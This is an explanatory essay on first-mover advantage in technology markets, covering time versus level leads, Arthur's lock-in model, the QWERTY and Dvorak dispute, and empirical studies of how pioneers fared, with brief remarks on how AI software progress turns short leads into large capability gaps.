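# First-mover advantage in technological competition: when early leads last and when rivals catch up

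## What a technological lead is and how a race can end

First-mover advantage is the benefit that a firm, a country or a biological lineage gets from entering a field or adopting a technology before its rivals. Most people accept that being first can help, but they disagree about how long the advantage lasts. That question also matters for which countries grow rich, who comes out ahead in an arms race and, more recently, whether the first developer of very capable AI could stay ahead permanently.

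In telephones, the first mover lasted. Alexander Graham Bell's company began selling telephones in 1877, and the Bell System, the group of companies that grew out of it, dominated telephony in North America for more than a century, until a US antitrust case broke it up in 1984. But *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), a study of how first entrants fared in 50 product categories, points out that Bell dominated only after settling a patent dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, and that the settlement required it to pay 20 percent of its revenues for 17 years.

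In spreadsheets, the first mover lost its lead. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which came out in 1979 and sold about a million copies. According to Power's *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*, the people behind VisiCalc were slow to respond to the IBM PC, and its developers got into a legal fight with its publisher. Mitch Kapor, who had been VisiCalc's product manager for about six months, founded Lotus in 1982. Its program, 1-2-3, was easier to use and could also draw charts. Lotus took in $53 million in 1983 and $156 million in 1984, and in 1985 it bought the firm that had written VisiCalc and discontinued the program.

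### Who counts as first

The *first mover*, or pioneer, is the first firm, country or lineage to enter a field or use a technology. The *early leader* is whoever leads while the field is first growing fast, often not the first mover. In mainframe computers, the first mover was Remington Rand, which sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the business by 1955. A *follower* is any competitor behind the leader, even a first mover that others have passed.

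People tend to confuse a market's pioneer with its eventual leader. About 30 manufacturers were already selling copying machines when Xerox entered the market in 1959, yet most people think of Xerox as the pioneer. Apple has a similar reputation in personal computers, though MITS, a small company in Albuquerque, entered that market earlier. Golder and Tellis suspect that surveys of companies contain the same error, because employees of a dominant firm come to believe that their firm was first. If eventual winners are labeled pioneers after the fact, pioneers will seem to win more often than they do.

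Whether a firm was first also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Richard Mattessich had put accounting spreadsheets on mainframe computers in the early 1960s, so VisiCalc was first only if personal computers count as a separate field. That seems reasonable, but if fields are defined narrowly enough, every leader can be called the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. Golder and Tellis therefore use broad, distinctive categories and count the first firm to sell a product, not the first to invent it or build a working model. By that rule Bell was first in telephones, although they date a working model by another inventor to 1865.

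### Three outcomes

A race can end in *winner-takes-all*, where one competitor ends up with nearly everything, as Bell did for most of a century. It can end in *coexistence*, where several competitors last side by side. Or it can show *turnover*, where there is always a leader but the leader changes.

Coexistence is less dramatic than the other two outcomes and easy to overlook. In one set of 371 consumer-goods businesses that Golder and Tellis review, self-described pioneers held 29 percent of their markets on average, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent. These figures are decent evidence that a market can support several firms at once, but poor evidence about the value of being first, because the database covers only surviving businesses and relies on their own classifications.

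Many real cases fall between the pure types. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, is still dominant, but its rivals hold a large share of the market's value. Bitcoin made up 58 to 59 percent of the total value of all cryptocurrencies in early 2026, while Ethereum, its largest rival, had just over 10 percent and thousands of others shared the rest, according to ABP Live's *Are Altcoins Losing Ground To Bitcoin In The New Crypto Cycle?* (2026).

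Market shares at a single date cannot show whether a leader will stay ahead, so the length of time one watches matters as much as the shares. In 1984 spreadsheets looked like a winner-takes-all market, with Lotus as the industry standard. But Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in 1987, and for nearly three years Excel was the only spreadsheet that ran on Windows. By 1995 it led the market. One program was far ahead at each date, but the lead changed hands twice over sixteen years.

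### Time leads and level leads

A technology leader can be ahead in two senses, which are often confused. A *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. A *level lead* is how many times better or bigger the leader is at a given moment.

Under steady exponential growth, a constant lead in time is also a constant lead in level, measured as the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's. If capability doubles every year, a leader one year ahead is always twice as capable as its rival, and a leader two years ahead is four times as capable. In general, if capability doubles every D years and the time lead is T years, the level lead is 2^(T/D).

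When the pace of progress changes, a lead measured in time and a lead measured in performance level can change by different amounts. If the leader stays one year ahead while the doubling time shortens from a year to three months, its performance lead grows from twofold to sixteenfold. If its performance lead instead stays at twofold, the same speed-up cuts the follower's delay from a year to three months. The two leads can even move in opposite directions. If the follower halves its delay from twelve months to six while the doubling time falls from twelve months to three, the leader goes from being twice as good as the follower to four times as good.

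If a technology improves by the same amount each year, a one-year lead becomes less noticeable over time. It might mean a score of 2 against 1 at the start and 101 against 100 after 99 years, when hardly anyone would notice the difference. If growth keeps accelerating, the same one-year lead produces an ever larger lead in performance.

AI software improves quickly, so a short lead in time can mean a large technological lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an estimate by Eth and Davidson that better software has recently doubled the effective computing power of AI systems about every six months. At that rate, a one-year lead means four times the effective computing power, and a three-month lead means about 1.4 times. A system with four times the effective computing power may not be four times as useful, however. Sytsma assumes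 that only half of software progress counts toward the quality of a country's technology, which would shrink a one-year lead to about a factor of two.

Time leads are usually easier to measure than level leads because they require only dates. Measuring a level lead requires a scale on which "twice as good" means something, such as income or cost per unit; a test score may not qualify. Strictly defined, though, a time lead is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. People can observe only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two figures agree if both sides advance at the same rate, but a follower that is copying quickly will cover the same ground in less time than the leader did.

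### The gap equation

Whether a lead lasts depends on how the gap changes from year to year. The simplest rule works with the natural logarithm of the level lead, written Δ. When the leader is twice as good, Δ is about 0.69; when the two are level, Δ is zero. The rule is:

dΔ/dt = λΔ

The gap grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, and the number λ (lambda) sets the direction and speed. Sytsma builds a larger model of economic rivalry around an equation of this form.

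Since Δ is a difference between two logarithms, its rate of change is the leader's growth rate minus the follower's. If λ is −0.14 a year and the leader is twice as good, the follower is growing about 10 percentage points a year faster than the leader. If the leader is four times as good, the difference is about 19 points. A natural explanation is that a follower who is further behind has more to copy.

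At that value Δ halves in about five years, because the half-life is ln 2 divided by 0.14. Halving a logarithm means taking the square root of the ratio, so large leads melt fast at first: a hundredfold lead falls to tenfold in five years and to a little over threefold in ten. With λ at +0.14 the opposite happens, and the ratio squares about every five years. Starting from a twofold lead:

| Years elapsed | λ = −0.14 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.14 |
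|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 2 times | 17 times |
| 20 | 1.04 times | 2 times | about 89,000 times |

The middle column is the fixed time lead under steady growth. Neither side gains on the other.

Nobody knows the right λ for a technology that is still new. In his simulations, Sytsma lets it range from −0.30, where the gap Δ halves in a little over two years, to +0.50, where it doubles in well under two. He takes the negative values from studies of how fast research investment loses its value, for which the standard assumption is 15 percent a year. I think this is the best available proxy, but it is a loose one, because research can lose its value without any rival having caught up. The positive end of the range has no historical precedent and represents AI that improves itself.

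With a constant positive λ, the equation soon produces absurd numbers, like the last entry in the table. Sytsma notes that if the pull toward catching up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would approach a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. The equation also cannot describe overtaking, because a negative λ brings Δ ever closer to zero but never past it. A change of leader needs some further cause. In spreadsheets the cause was a change of platform, as Lotus rose with the IBM PC and Excel with Windows.

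### What decides the outcome

λ describes whether the gap closes or widens, which depends on whether being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead or whether rivals can cheaply copy what the leader paid to learn.

The size of the gap between competitors does not determine whether more than one can survive. Two products of nearly equal quality may split a market, or buyers may converge on one of them because everyone else uses it. A leader can also pull far ahead in general while weaker competitors survive in a niche, meaning a set of conditions in which they do better than the leader.

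A leader can use its lead to control some rivals without gaining control of the whole field, as Lotus did. It bought VisiCalc's maker and shut the product down. It also sued the makers of two lookalike programs and won a 1990 court ruling that protected its menus. According to Power, Lotus won the legal battles but still lost the market to Microsoft.

States have means that software companies lack, and two terms describe the most extreme possibilities. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, which may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. Bostrom (2005), the philosopher who introduced that term, defines a *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

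## Why a small lead in a market can grow

Most businesses find it harder to grow as they get bigger. Norway, for example, has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once builders have used the best ones, each further dam costs more, so hydropower ends up sharing the energy market with oil. This example comes from *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's page on the economist best known for analysing the opposite case, *increasing returns*, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. The economist Alfred Marshall saw by 1890 that when rival firms all benefit in this way, an early lead is enough to capture the whole market, but he had no way to predict which of them would get that lead.

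### Where the advantage comes from

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces the benefits of being first to a lead in technology, control of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face when they switch suppliers.

A technological lead lasts only while the pioneer can keep its knowledge to itself. Lieberman and Montgomery's later *First-mover/pioneer strategies* cites a 1984 comparison which found that patents mattered in relatively few industries, while lead time and accumulated production experience mattered in many. A leader can also use the profits from one product generation to win the next. In memory chips, Samsung entered each new generation first, earned high profits while few rivals were selling, and spent them on being first again.

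Scarce assets include raw materials, good locations and a place in buyers' minds. Researchers who studied discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, found that the first chains kept their advantage even though the stores were much alike.

Switching costs are whatever a buyer loses by leaving, such as staff training, software that works only with the old machine, or points in an airline's frequent-flyer programme. If they are high enough, they cause *lock-in*, where users no longer switch, even to something better.

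Lieberman and Montgomery later added a fourth source, *network effects*, which exist when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Standards, Modularity, and Innovation*, Langlois and Savage count a 1985 model by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro among the influential models of such markets. The value to a buyer depends on the size of the *compatible* network, which may include other firms' customers. Buyers also have to guess how big that network will become, so a product can win simply because people expect it to.

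A good shop site or a loyalty scheme slows rivals down, which moves λ in the gap equation up toward zero. Learning and network effects can push λ above zero, because each new customer makes the product cheaper or better for the next one.

### The learning curve

In many kinds of manufacturing, the cost of making one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the producer's cumulative output doubles. If that percentage, the *learning rate*, is 20, unit cost follows the formula

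cost = c × Q^(−0.32)

where Q is the number of units made so far and c is the cost of the first. The exponent is chosen so that doubling Q multiplies the cost by 0.8. A firm with four times its rival's experience is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the rival's. With ten times the experience it is about 48 percent. This assumes that nothing the leader learns leaks to the rival, and in practice a good deal does.

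Even if no know-how leaks to rivals, the cost advantage from a head start in experience can shrink. Suppose the leader has made 4,000 units and the follower 1,000, and from now on each makes 1,000 a year. After ten years the totals are 14,000 and 11,000, and the leader's cost advantage has fallen from 36 percent to about 7, although the follower is still three years behind.

The leader keeps its 36 percent cost advantage only if it goes on selling four times as much as the follower. To widen the gap, it has to sell more than four times as much, for instance by cutting its price to take a larger share. So learning produces increasing returns only where lower costs bring in more sales.

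### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur resolved Marshall's puzzle by modeling a market one buyer at a time in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, and each must buy immediately and keep the purchase for good. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices or advertise. There are two equally common types of buyer, and they arrive in random order.

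For example, suppose that "A-fans" value A at 10 and B at 8, and that "B-fans" have the reverse preference. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, because use brings improvements. A B-fan will then buy A only if 8 + 0.1 × (users of A) is more than 10 + 0.1 × (users of B), which happens when A is more than 20 users ahead. In general, the threshold is the strength of the preference divided by the benefit each user adds, here 2 ÷ 0.1.

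| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A to a B-fan | Value of B to a B-fan | The B-fan buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 30 | 15 | 11.0 | 11.5 | B |
| 35 | 15 | 11.5 | 11.5 | either |
| 36 | 15 | 11.6 | 11.5 | A |
| 136 | 15 | 21.6 | 11.5 | A |

Until one technology's lead reaches the threshold, all buyers choose their favourite, and the gap between A and B moves up or down by one depending on who happens to arrive. This is a random walk, the same process as a gambler's winnings from betting on tosses of a fair coin. Eventually one technology leads by 21. From then on both types of buyer choose it, so its lead grows with every purchase and the other technology never sells again.

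Chance alone determines the winner here. An observer who knew every preference and every cost could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but would have only a 50% chance of naming the right one. The deciding lead is also small. With these numbers, lock-in takes 441 buyers on average, and if it happens at exactly that point, the split is 231 to 210. Market shares would still look close even though the outcome was already settled.

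If A gains 10 users before B appears, its chance of winning rises to about 74 percent. If A has the market to itself for the first 21 buyers, it always wins, unless B is better by enough to make up for its missing users. The advantage B needs grows as A gains users over time. Once A has 100 users, even a buyer who naturally prefers B would need it to start out worth 18 instead of 10.

The outcome depends on the sign of that 0.1. If each adopter subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, as when popularity drives up the price of a scarce input, buyers would turn to whichever technology was behind, and the two would end up with equal shares. If earlier adopters had no effect on later buyers, the gap would vary at random but become trivial relative to the size of the market. After 10,000 buyers, a typical split would be about 50.5% to 49.5%.

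Modest subsidies cannot undo lock-in either. In the table's last row, a government that wanted B-fans to buy B would have to pay each of them more than 10, which is more than B was worth to them at the outset. The required subsidy rises with every further sale of A. Arthur also warned that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology can tip the whole market and drive out the winner.

### How the better technology can lose

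If A-fans in the example value A at 12 instead of 10, A becomes the better technology overall, because a market entirely on A would give the average buyer one unit more than a market entirely on B. A-fans also become harder to convert, switching only when B is more than 40 users ahead. B still wins about one time in three, because an early run of B-fans can give it that lead.

A good technology can also lose without bad luck if it is worth less to its first users. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce an example from Arthur in which all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 once it has 100 users. Technology B is worth 4 at first and 34 with 100 users. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second. Everyone ends up with A, although B would have been better for any market of more than about 30 people.

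The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of these ideas, think such examples work only because they leave out what people do to avoid bad outcomes. If someone owned B, the owner could pay early buyers to choose it and earn the money back later. In the example, the owner would have to pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 units, and later buyers would then choose B without being paid. But if A already had 100 users, the owner would have to pay 54 buyers a total of about 435 units. So the objection is much stronger against lock-in that someone sees coming than against lock-in that has already happened.

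They also object that Arthur's buyers have no foresight. If the first buyers knew that 100 more were coming, they would choose B. The objection holds if everyone agrees on which technology has the better future. But buyers who expect A to win will buy A for that reason, and Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely.

Their last theoretical point is that the slow starter must gain more from each new user than its rival. They consider this unusual, since network effects should be about equally strong for two rival standards. The criticism is fair for the example with identical buyers, but it does not apply to the version with two types of buyer, where both technologies gain exactly 0.1 per user and the better one still loses a third of the time.

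The contest between the Beta and VHS home video formats is good evidence for the critics. Sony's Beta had a two-year head start, and Sanyo, Toshiba and Zenith adopted it. But Sony had chosen a small cassette that at first recorded only one hour, too short for a film or a football game. Sony then slowed the tape to fit two hours, at lower quality. Matsushita, the company behind VHS, had chosen a bigger cassette and reached four hours by slowing its own tape. The extra recording time mattered more to buyers than Beta's head start, and they overwhelmingly preferred VHS at nearly the same price ($1,000 for RCA's VHS machine and $996 for Zenith's Beta machine). Liebowitz and Margolis also cite product tests from the time that found no clear difference in picture quality.

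### The QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard has been the main test case for lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) brought it into economics. Christopher Sholes filed for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could impress customers by typing the name quickly.

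QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Other designs soon avoided jamming altogether, and some had an arguably more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the home row that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

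David attributed this to the spread of touch typing, which was taught on Remington's layout from the late 1880s. Offices wanted the machine that most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Typists also could not easily change their habits, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

So far the story is a plausible example of Arthur's model. David also called QWERTY the wrong standard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

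Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They tracked down the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of a group that promotes Dvorak's keyboard. Their popular account, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes what the main studies measured:

| Study | Training on Dvorak | Result | Comparison group on QWERTY |
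|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 (14 typists) | 83 hours | speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent | 18 typists, who gained 28 percent |
| Earle Strong for the US government, mid-1950s (10 typists) | well over 100 hours just to regain their old speed | slower progress afterwards than the comparison group | 10 typists of matched skill |
| Western Electric, 1973 (6 typists) | 104 hours | 2.6 percent faster than before | none |
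| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | 97.6 percent of their old speed | none |

The Navy result is unreliable. The report does not explain how the typists were chosen. The experimenters calculated the QWERTY group's gain from the averages of its first four and last four tests, but calculated the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last tests alone. Averaging the early tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Strong later reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had run the experiment.

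The other studies are better evidence, though a few dozen typists is a small sample for settling the question. Even if the whole Western Electric gain came from the keyboard, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to make up for the 104 hours of training. Some of the gain probably came from practice, because experienced typists also speed up when they get more training on QWERTY.

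All four studies retrained people who could already type, so they tested whether switching from QWERTY is worthwhile and are poor evidence on which layout a beginner should learn. Dvorak did compare beginners, but the groups differed in age, ability and school. Analyses of hand and finger movements put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points. It seems safe to conclude that Dvorak's keyboard never had the 20 to 40 percent advantage Apple once advertised, though a small advantage remains possible.

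So the critics have the stronger case that the market did not make an expensive mistake, but whether an early lead decided the outcome is a separate question. Liebowitz and Margolis say QWERTY won in open competition, and they found newspaper reports of many typing contests in 1888 and 1889. Thomas Osborne typed 179 words in one minute on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also rejects the idea that QWERTY was an accident and treats it and its French and German relatives as efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

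But the fast typists on a rival machine make it harder to argue that QWERTY was superior. If several layouts were about equally good, a small early lead could have decided which one won without doing any harm. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history can fix a choice in this harmless way, which they call first-degree path dependence. They deny that markets get stuck with a worse option when a better one is known and worth switching to.

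Experiments have not produced a clear case of lasting attachment to an inferior product either. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes work by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for one in laboratory markets and found none. Their result counts against the strongest fears about lock-in, although participants in an experiment can coordinate a switch much more easily than the world's typists can.

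### When there is room for several winners

One standard can take over a market while several firms share the sales. Remington's QWERTY layout became the standard for typewriters, and competitors who adopted it went on selling their own machines, some of them successfully.

In Arthur's model, nobody has a reason to switch if the two technologies are compatible, however many more users one side has. If each new user adds 0.1 to the value of both A and B, because all users belong to one network, A-fans always prefer A by 2 and B-fans always prefer B by 2.

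Compatibility can also help a newcomer against an established product. The first American colour television system, from CBS, could not show existing black-and-white programmes, and existing sets could not receive its colour broadcasts. It failed, and colour television spread only after RCA introduced a system that was compatible with black-and-white television, so its customers benefited from the existing network immediately.

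People who use several products at once also weaken lock-in. Many people have more than one messaging app, and most shops accept more than one brand of payment card. If half the buyers in Arthur's example took both A and B, the gap would still drift toward one of the barriers, though half as fast. The losing technology would then keep half of all new buyers instead of none, as long as those buyers still found both worth having.

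Lock-in also needs network benefits large enough to outweigh differences in taste. If each type of buyer valued its favourite at 28 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 20 users to 200, and lock-in would take about 40,000 buyers on average. A market of 5,000 buyers would almost certainly stay divided. The market would also stay divided if additional users stopped adding value after the first 15, because A could then gain at most 1.5, too little to win over a B-fan.

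Cotton mills used two spinning technologies until the 1920s because their needs differed. Ring spinning was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the older mule could handle more, so mills chose according to the cotton they could get. The Beta videotape format also survived among professional broadcasters because its way of threading the tape made editing easier. They rarely exchanged tapes with people who recorded films at home, so they lost little by using a different format.

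## What became of the firms that were first

In the 1980s, the evidence that being first gave firms an advantage looked strong. Most of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of survey answers from businesses. Pioneers in PIMS held about 30 percent of their markets on average, early followers 19 percent and late entrants 13 percent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*. More than 70 percent of market leaders were pioneers.

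A separate database of brands, called ASSESSOR, gave similar results. The second brand to enter a market got 71 percent as much market share as the pioneer, and the third got 58 percent. Kalyanaram and colleagues (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, condensed such findings into a rule of thumb for packaged consumer goods and prescription ulcer drugs:

share of the nth entrant ≈ share of the pioneer ÷ √n

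The rule matches the ASSESSOR figures, since 1/√2 is 0.71 and 1/√3 is 0.58. With three brands, the pioneer would hold 1 ÷ (1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or 44 percent of the market. With five, it would hold 31 percent. So even in the studies most favourable to pioneers, the pioneer leads but falls far short of taking the whole market.

The rule also holds only on average, and a later entrant with a better product can overtake the pioneer. The ulcer drug Zantac had fewer side effects than the pioneer. Within a few years of its launch in the early 1980s, it was the world's best-selling prescription drug, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013).

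### Missing failures and doubtful pioneers

Both databases covered only firms that were still in business. If five of ten pioneers go bankrupt and the other five each hold 30 percent of their markets, a survey of the survivors will show an average market share of 30 percent, although the average for all ten is 15 percent. This distortion is called *survivorship bias*.

Businesses in PIMS also classified themselves, with one person in each answering whether it was "one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services". Several rivals in the same market could say yes, and 52 percent of all businesses did. That makes the 70 percent figure much less impressive, because about half of market leaders would be pioneers even if going first gave no advantage.

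Almost half of the PIMS pioneers led their markets. Together with the other two percentages, this implies that about a third of all businesses in the database were market leaders. In markets with four or more competitors, at most a quarter of the businesses in a representative sample could be leaders. So either PIMS overrepresented market leaders or its market definitions were very narrow.

### Tracing the real pioneers

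Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by relying on what people wrote while each market was young. They gathered information from 450 articles and 125 books on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Old sources can contradict what people now assume. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "world's biggest chain of highway restaurants" and a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", descriptions that a reader today would take to mean McDonald's.

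In 14 of the 50 categories, such as flour, soap and tea, the trade was too old for the first seller to be identified, so the main results cover the other 36. Of the 36 pioneers in those categories, 17 (47 percent) had failed, meaning that nobody still sold the product under the pioneer's original brand name. The pioneers' average market share in 1990 was 10 percent, counting failed brands as zero, and only four (11 percent) were market leaders.

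The surviving pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample had an average market share of 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for all pioneers in the sample. The PIMS average was 30 percent, so its omission of failed pioneers accounts for about half of the gap between the two studies. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from their use of historical records instead of surveys to identify pioneers.

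They also followed the early leaders, which had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average and did far better:

| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in historical records | Early leaders in historical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Proportion leading their market | almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Proportion that failed | not recorded | 47% | 8% |

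The early leaders look so much like the PIMS pioneers that many PIMS pioneers were probably early leaders that had misclassified themselves.

The ASSESSOR researchers listed Miller Lite, launched in 1975, as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had entered in 1961. In safety razors, Star came first, in 1876. Gillette entered 27 years later and became the lasting leader. Golder and Tellis attribute its lead to constant innovation, even when a new razor took sales from its older ones.

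Pioneers that took the lead rarely kept it for long. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years, often before the product was selling in significant numbers. Golder and Tellis found that only Crisco, a vegetable shortening introduced in 1911, clearly owed its lasting lead to being first. The other three pioneers that still led were Bell in telephones, RCA in colour televisions and Coca-Cola in colas. Coca-Cola's original recipe contained caffeine and cocaine, which probably helped repeat sales as much as being first did.

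### How far to trust these figures

The sample has only 36 categories, so if they were a random draw, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30 to 65 percent. Even 30 percent is far above the rate in the ASSESSOR study, which had no known failures among its pioneers.

If anything, the choice of categories favoured pioneers. Golder and Tellis included seven categories because their pioneers were famous, and only 29 percent of those pioneers had failed, compared with 53 percent in the 17 recent consumer categories. All 36 categories were markets that took off, so the sample excludes firms that pioneered products nobody wanted.

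The results also depend on how markets are defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer of plain-paper copying and should not count as a follower in copiers. Reclassifying Xerox would make little difference, raising the number of leading pioneers from four to five, or 14 percent of pioneers, but many other categories could be redefined in the same way. Golder and Tellis themselves count Coca-Cola as a follower in soft drinks, where Vernors came first, and as the pioneer in colas.

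The comparison with early leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it was already leading its market when sales took off. The group therefore leaves out any firm that entered 13 years late and failed. Choosing to enter late doesn't guarantee that a firm will become an early leader. A fairer test would compare pioneers with all the firms that entered soon after them, including those that failed.

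### Survival and profit

*Order of market entry and survival risk*, Min's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compares the survival of pioneers and early followers in industrial goods. The 55 pioneers of really new products survived no better than the 101 early followers, but the 184 pioneers of incremental innovations survived significantly better than the 298 early followers. A plausible reason is that the pioneer of a really new product has to guess what buyers want, while a firm that improves an existing product can already see what sells.

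Kalyanaram and colleagues likewise found no link between order of entry and long-term survival, though they called this result preliminary. If it is right, the high failure rate among Golder and Tellis's pioneers may be due more to the risks of new markets, which early followers also face, than to being first.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied 45 office products and consumer durables in *First in, First out?* (2004) and found that, on average, pioneers survived for less time when network effects were stronger. Network effects can make a small lead grow, but they help whichever firm has the most users when the market takes off, and by then that may not be the pioneer. The pattern reversed for technologically intense and more radical products, and large pioneers gained more from network effects than small ones.

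Compatibility also affects a pioneer's odds of survival. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 2010 study in which Wang and colleagues found that stronger network effects improved the pioneer's odds compared with followers when each new generation of a product worked with the last but rival brands did not work together. Stronger network effects worsened those odds when rival brands worked together but successive generations did not. That makes sense, because the pioneer then has to share its network with rivals and loses it when the next generation arrives.

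Survival is an imperfect measure of success because many founders hope to sell their company to a larger one. Profit is closer to what most firms want, but few studies measure it. In a 1997 analysis described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that researchers who measured success by market share were far more likely to find that pioneers did well. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded market share and several other design choices they considered doubtful, no evidence of an advantage remained.

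Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Buyers still favoured the pioneers in the later years, but the pioneers' higher costs outweighed that advantage. Being first may still be worthwhile, because early profits are worth more than later ones. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar of profit in year 15 is worth only about 24 cents at launch. But the study also used PIMS data, which leaves out firms that failed and relies on firms to identify themselves as pioneers, so the typical real pioneer probably did worse than these results suggest.

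### When later technology is better

Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) tried to explain why some pioneers keep their lead and others do not in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*. In their model, buyers have different tastes, and the pioneer can claim the best position in the market before rivals enter. But later entrants can use newer technology, which gives them lower costs and higher quality, an advantage the paper calls a *vintage effect*.

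A vintage effect can be large. Suppose the cost of making a product with the latest equipment falls by 10 percent a year. A pioneer still using 13-year-old equipment would then have costs about four times as high as a firm that enters today. If costs fell by 3 percent a year, the pioneer's would be about one and a half times as high. The pioneer can buy new equipment too, but it may be reluctant to scrap a factory that still works or to launch a product that would take sales from its existing ones.

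Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra tested the model on 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where vintage effects were strong. They did better where buyers cared about variety and worse where buyers cared about quality. This fits the model, because a buyer who likes the pioneer's flavour has little reason to switch, whereas everyone prefers a sharper picture or a more reliable car. The finding about variety and quality is less certain than the one about vintage effects, because the researchers had data on buyers' preferences for only 12 of the categories.

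Among the pioneers that Golder and Tellis traced, 67 percent of those selling durable goods had failed, compared with 28 percent of those selling non-durable goods, where technology changes less. The pioneers of 2G mobile networks in Europe had an advantage in market share and profit but lost both advantages when 3G arrived, according to a 2016 study summarised in UCLA Anderson Review.

In these cases the pioneer entered the market first, but this did not give it a lasting lead in the product itself. Later entrants could begin with the newer technology, without repeating the pioneer's earlier steps.

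### Whether stronger firms go first

Pioneers and followers may be different kinds of firm to begin with, which can make going first look valuable even when it makes no difference. Suppose strong firms succeed 60 percent of the time and weak firms 30 percent, regardless of when they enter. If 80 percent of pioneers are strong but only 40 percent of followers are, then 54 percent of pioneers will succeed, compared with 42 percent of followers.

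Firms seem to sort themselves into early and late entrants by their skills and resources. Kalyanaram and colleagues report that these differ among pioneers, early followers and late entrants. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that entering the disk-drive industry early helped firms only if they had strong technology.

But the firms that go first can also be the weaker ones. Gregory Carpenter, a marketing professor, told Kellogg Insight that pioneers are often short of money, while rich companies can afford to wait and then outspend them. If weak firms tend to go first, a simple comparison of pioneers with later entrants makes going first look worse than it is.

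Statistical adjustment does not settle whether going first caused pioneers' success. In one of the PIMS studies, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, but the effect of pioneering became slightly negative, and statistically insignificant, once the researchers adjusted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. Pioneers may have done well because they were good firms, or going first may have helped them build better products, in which case the adjustment removed part of the advantage it was supposed to measure. Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers compare each pioneer with an estimate of how the same firm would have done if it had not gone first. This is the right comparison, but it relies on an outcome that nobody can observe.

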